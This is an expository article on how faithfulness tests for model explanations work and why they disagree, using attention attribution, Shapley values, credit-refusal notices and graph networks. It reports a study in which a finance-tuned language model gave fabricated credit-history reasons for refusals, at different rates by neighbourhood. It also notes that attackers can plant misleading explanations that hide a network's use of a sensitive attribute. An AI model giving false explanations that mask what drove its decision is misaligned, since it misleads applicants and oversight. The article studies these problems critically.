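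AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples. It removes random parts of each input 32 times and fits the scores to the changes in the output. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new answer then needs no deletions. On new examples, AT2 predicted the effects of deletion better than average attention or gradients did, and about as accurately as methods that run at least 32 deletions for every answer. The model also answered questions better when passages that AT2 scored as unimportant were removed from the input.

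This partly answers the case that Bastings and Filippova made against attention in 2020. They argued that convenience was no reason to use it, because computing gradients requires only one backward pass. AT2 took less than an eighth as long as a backward pass and was more accurate than the gradient method in the comparison. There is now a good argument for using attention to find important inputs, if the heads are weighted as in AT2. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only one simple gradient score, and they used deletion both to train AT2 and to judge it. They also found that plain averages were quite inaccurate for one of their models, so the 2020 argument still holds against ordinary attention heat maps.

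*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a small network on the attention weights of separate heads, in this case BERT's, but its training target is the words that people, or a language model imitating them, marked as reasons. The network matched human marks better than 13 other methods on all three tasks. On hate speech, for example, its F1 score was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the next best method. Mihaila considers agreement with people a more principled standard than deletion for high-stakes uses. But the network isn't trained on what influenced the classifier, so its highlights could reassure the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example even when the classifier relied on something else.

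Mihaila trained only on correct predictions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, which learns to predict deletion effects from attention to parts of an image, also used only correct answers. A developer looking for the cause of an error would need evidence that these methods work when the model is wrong.

### Predicting the model on related inputs

A written explanation has no scores to rank, so deletion tests don't apply to it directly. In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues proposed a standard that does apply, under which an explanation is faithful if it makes the model's answers to similar inputs easier to predict. For 18 language models, they found that the explanations corrected 11 to 37 per cent of an observer's wrong predictions.

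The result depends on which inputs count as related. Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. They paired each record with another real record that differed in at most two features. If two patients differ only in age and the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention age. They chose real records because invented changes can produce impossible patients, and because changing one feature at a time doesn't reveal how a model combines features.

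The gain varied widely by subject, from 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8 per cent. The explanations produced a gain of 35.6 per cent, so they left out much that an observer could have used.

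Jacovi and Goldberg required an explanation to describe the model's reasoning accurately, but an inaccurate explanation can still predict the model's behaviour well. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from body weight alone but cites blood sugar in its explanations. Among ten related patients for whom its answer changes, weight and blood sugar change together in eight, and only weight changes in the other two. An observer who believes the explanation predicts eight of the ten answers correctly. If the observer would have got five right without it, the gain is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60 per cent, more than any of the 18 models achieved. Testing more pairs of patients who differ only in weight would expose the false explanation. However, no inputs would expose a false account of a sorting program if it described a different program that always produced the same list as the real one.

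A true explanation can also score badly. If observers already predict 99 of 100 answers correctly, the explanation can help them correct only one more, so a single lucky guess can change the gain by 100 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unstable in such cases. They also note that the measure is an average, which may not be enough where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

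Whether prediction is enough depends on what the user wants to do. A doctor who wants to predict how the diabetes model will treat the next patient could usually rely on the blood sugar. A developer who tried to correct the model by changing how it handles blood sugar would achieve nothing.

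## November 2026: why tests of faithfulness disagree, and how to choose one

Tests of faithfulness measure different things, much as the doctor and the developer want different things from an explanation. In the review where either "awful" or "terrible" is enough for a high score and "slow" adds a little, the best one-word explanation depends on the test. "Slow" does better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, with 0.05 against 0 for "awful". "Awful" does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.05 against 0.90 for "slow".

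In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega study such reversals. They call two criteria non-equivalent if there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the criteria rank in opposite orders. Their proof uses sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion, infidelity, which other researchers introduced in 2019 for full sets of importance scores:

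infidelity = average of ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here, I is a change to the input, φ is the list of importance scores, and s is the model's score for the predicted class. φ · I is the fall in s predicted from the importance scores, and the expression in square brackets is the actual fall. If the change deletes words, the predicted fall is the sum of those words' importance scores. An explanation with lower infidelity counts as more faithful.

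The table applies this to the leave-one-out scores (0, 0 and 0.05) and the Shapley values (0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) of the same review.

| Deleted words | Actual fall | Fall predicted by leave-one-out scores | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| awful | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| terrible | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| slow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| awful, terrible | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| awful, slow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
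| terrible, slow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The leave-one-out scores have an average infidelity of 0 over the three single deletions and 0.27 over the three pairs. The Shapley values average 0.135 in both cases. So the ranking can reverse within a single criterion, depending on which deletions we average over.

Shanklin and colleagues' own example has four features and a model whose score never falls when a feature is added. They compare three sets of importance scores, using the top two features of each as the rationale:

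| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion, so someone could cite a published criterion to present any of the three as the most faithful.

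### Three choices in every test

To show where such criteria differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form:

faithfulness of e = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

The explanation is e, and the distribution ν determines which altered inputs x′ the tester compares with the original input x. The rule ℓ defines what counts as a favourable response from the model, and A combines the results of the comparisons into one number.

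| Criterion | Altered input x′ | Favourable response | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | the text without the rationale | a large fall, s(x) − s(x′) | none needed, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | a score that stays high, s(x′) − s(x) | none needed |
| Infidelity | the input after a random change I | a small error, −( s(x) − s(x′) − φ · I )² | average over the changes |

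In this form, two of the formulas have their signs reversed so that a higher score always means a more faithful explanation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use different altered texts and count different responses in the explanation's favour. The two versions of infidelity in the worked example differ only in their altered texts.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria this way, and each rewritten criterion ranks explanations exactly as the original does. In one group of criteria, importance scores should match the changes in the output. In another, altering the highlighted features should change the output. In the rest, the highlighted features alone should support the prediction, or altering the other features should make little difference.

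The definition of non-equivalence requires only one reversal, so the proof shows that the three criteria can conflict but not how often they do. The common form covers only importance scores and rationales, and only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes Hooker and colleagues' method, which retrains the model after removing inputs. The division into three parts isn't always unique, because moving a calculation from one part to another sometimes leaves every ranking the same.

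A more important restriction is that the rule ℓ may use the model only through its scores for x and x′. No test of this form can distinguish two models that give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently.

### The reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues think a tester has to justify the three choices by how the explanation will be used. Jacovi and Goldberg had made faithfulness depend on what readers expect of a highlight. Shanklin and colleagues also consider the rules that govern an explanation and the purposes it serves, using the example of a credit refusal in the United States.

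A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the principal reasons, or say that they are available on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids leaving out a principal one. The Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The rule puts faithfulness before plausibility, because the lender must disclose a reason it actually used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with creditworthiness isn't clear.

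The rule doesn't say how to find the principal reasons when a complex model makes the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method, which the bank later sought to patent. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. They divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, using Shapley values in which "absent" means "set to the reference value". The scores are log-odds of default, so higher is worse. With two factors, the share of the first is

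E₁ = ½ [ f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂) ] + ½ [ f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂) ]

where D marks the declined applicant's values and A the approved profile's. The formula averages the effect of the first factor over both possible values of the second. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues turn this selection into a test of faithfulness. The tester replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and records how far the score falls. A notice does well if the score falls further when the group contains more of the factors the notice names, as measured by a correlation. To reproduce the bank's ranking, the tester must give each group a specific weight based on its size. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three counts twice as much as each pair.

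The bank's own choice of reasons always gets the top score on this test, because the test is the bank's method in another form. The score is therefore no evidence that the method is right. The test is useful because it shows the choices built into the method, including the reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together.

### Compared with which applicant?

The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods for credit scores. In both, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. The first method uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

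Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use) and 10 points for length of credit history. Applicants who only just passed average 35 and 15 points, so the applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points, for utilisation. All applicants average 32 and 30 points, so against them the largest shortfall is 20 points, for credit history. The points add up, so the linearity assumption holds exactly, but the main reason still depends on which group the applicant is compared with.

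Nair and colleagues describe several possible reference profiles and leave the choice to the lender. Lenders commonly use values near the best possible, but Nair and colleagues find the median more reasonable. A lender can also use the closest profile that the model would approve, so that the applicant learns the smallest change that would have been enough. This profile varies by applicant, which makes it harder to explain to many customers, and it depends on a boundary that the lender has only estimated. The lender can also limit the search to approved profiles that differ from the applicant's only in things the applicant can change.

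Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting supports a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, and it is meant to help applicants see where they fell short. Comparing them with an outstanding applicant might point them to a weakness that many approved borrowers share. Shanklin and colleagues also cite the CFPB's first example, but its second example, the average of all applicants, is equally acceptable, so the purpose of the notice is a stronger argument for this choice than the text of the rule.

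### Factors that act together

How to treat interactions between inputs is still an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
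| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are more than 6 above the reference. The applicant's are 9.5 above it. Correcting the utilisation figure alone would reduce the gap to 5.5, which is low enough for approval, while correcting the missed payments alone would leave it at 6.5. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file is wrong, the notice gives them no reason to check it.

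Ranking the factors by their separate effects would solve this problem, but it could leave out important factors. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, improving only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. The same thing happens to "awful" and "terrible" under leave-one-out scores. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice counts against the Shapley ranking here, but they don't supply a rule to replace it. They leave it to later work to justify the other two parts of the test, the favourable response and the way of combining results.

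How the lender groups the data can also change the list. If it treats credit history and utilisation as a single factor, "credit record", this factor has a share of 4 and comes first, but the applicant doesn't learn which part of the record to check. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) similarly points out that a high share for a group of data on revolving credit, such as credit cards, doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Even when the shares add up exactly to the difference in scores, the lender may have chosen an unsuitable reference.

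### Top reasons with legal force

A list of principal reasons is an arg-max explanation, and its ranking has legal consequences because the notice includes the fourth-ranked factor but may omit the fifth. To interpret the ranking, an applicant would need to know the reference profile and how the lender treated joint effects, but the list includes neither. The CFPB doesn't even require the lender to state in which direction a factor counted, so the lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

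Two notices can therefore list different reasons for the same refusal by the same model, and both can be accurate for the comparison they use. A lender could choose the comparison that produces the least embarrassing list. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use importance scores, so that researchers disclose such choices. A lender could disclose the main choice in a few words, such as "compared with applicants who narrowly qualified".

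Some reasons are wrong whichever reference profile is chosen. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on pairs of mortgage applications that differed in whether the property was in a minority or a White neighbourhood. One model adapted for finance cited credit history as a reason for refusal, although the prompt contained no credit information. For applications from Georgia, it did so in 52.6 per cent of the versions with a Black neighbourhood and 45.9 per cent of those with a White one. A lender that passed on this reason would give the applicant a false explanation, and the neighbourhood's influence would stay hidden.

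Congress intended the notices partly to discourage such discrimination, reasoning that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The CFPB has since narrowed its rules on discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, since July 2026 the rules no longer impose liability for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Lenders must still give accurate reasons and may not discriminate intentionally.

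### Is the disagreement a measurement error?

Researchers who found earlier conflicts between tests interpreted them differently. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) took them as a sign that the measurements were unreliable. They borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where consistent results are necessary but not sufficient for a test to be valid.

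They trained a network to recognise objects in small images and applied four saliency methods. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the network. One test removed the pixels with the highest scores first, which should make the network's confidence fall quickly. Another removed the pixels with the lowest scores first, which should make it fall slowly. The second test largely reversed the ranking from the first, and the edge detector did best on it. Results also depended on whether they replaced the removed pixels with an average colour or random colours.

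Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value they found was 0.48. The correlation between the test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first and one that alters single pixels was between 0 and 0.34, depending on the saliency method.

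One method may be more faithful for frogs and another for ships, so low agreement between images isn't necessarily an error. The reversal between the two orders of removal resembles the one between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Removing the top pixels measures how much the network depends on them, while removing the others measures how well it can do with only the top ones. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the tests weren't necessarily measuring the same thing. They used one network and one dataset, and present the result as proof only that such tests can be unreliable.

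In the review with "awful", "terrible" and "slow", the two criteria rank "slow" and "awful" in opposite orders. Measurement error can't explain this, because we know the rule and can calculate every score exactly, with no training, random replacement or unfamiliar input. In a trained model, measurement error and the difference between the criteria may both contribute to a disagreement. A developer can check for error first by repeating a test with a different replacement for the missing words.

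### Is faithfulness the wrong goal?

A more pessimistic reading comes from work on graph neural networks, which classify objects made of nodes and connections, such as molecules. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside the highlighted part affects the output and every change inside it does.

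Some graph neural networks are injective, meaning they keep different inputs distinct as they process them. Azzolin and colleagues proved that for this important class, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the entire graph. Any part of the graph can affect the output a little, so leaving any part out breaks the first condition. The explanation is useless because it is the same whatever the network has learned. They conclude that optimising for faithfulness is not always sensible.

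The strict standard fails in a different way on the film review. Highlighting "awful" and "terrible" breaks the first condition, because deleting "slow" lowers the score by 0.05. Highlighting all three words breaks the second, because deleting "awful" alone changes nothing. None of the eight possible sets of words meets both conditions. An accurate explanation still exists, because a single sentence stating the rule describes the model perfectly.

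The result therefore supports Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 argument against demanding perfect faithfulness, but it isn't an argument against faithfulness in general. Azzolin and colleagues say that explanations can still be faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. Their proof also doesn't apply to networks that first select part of the graph and then classify only that part. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues later found, in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026), that even these networks can give explanations unrelated to how they reach their labels. An attacker can plant such explanations to conceal the use of a sensitive attribute, and most existing tests can miss them. The team responded with a new test, so they evidently still consider faithfulness worth measuring.

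Their 2025 paper also shows that a faithfulness score depends on which changes the test makes. One common test deletes a random share of the highlighted connections. For one network, it gave a score of 18 when the top 30 per cent of connections were highlighted and 21 when the top 90 per cent were, so it didn't penalise highlighting nearly everything. When Azzolin and colleagues deleted a fixed number of connections instead, the scores were 54 and 34. They warn that a bank could mislead its customers by reporting a high faithfulness score without saying how it made these choices.

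### Choices that the definition leaves open

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the criteria disagree because a highlight can stand for different claims about the model. Highlighting "slow" could mean that deleting this word would lower the score more than deleting any other, which is true. It could also mean that this word alone would produce nearly the same score, which is false of "slow" but true of "awful". Once we choose one of these claims, the model's rule determines whether it is correct.

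This reading explains the film review better than the other two. The example shows that two tests can conflict when both are working properly. It can't show how much of the disagreement in real models has the same cause, because we built it to contain redundant words and no errors.

The reading also helps a developer choose a test. The developer first writes down the claim, then picks altered texts that could refute it. To find out whether removing a word from future reviews would change their labels, the developer should delete that word. To check a suspicion that a single word is enough to trigger a label, the developer should try the word alone or in otherwise neutral reviews. Sun likewise concludes that no single measure is enough for every task and application.

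Shanklin and colleagues go further and argue that the criteria share one understanding of faithfulness and differ only in such details. Their evidence is weaker here, because they included only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's outputs. They acknowledge that someone could instead require the explanation to match the model's internal computation. Their definition differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's on this point, so the two papers disagree about what faithfulness means.
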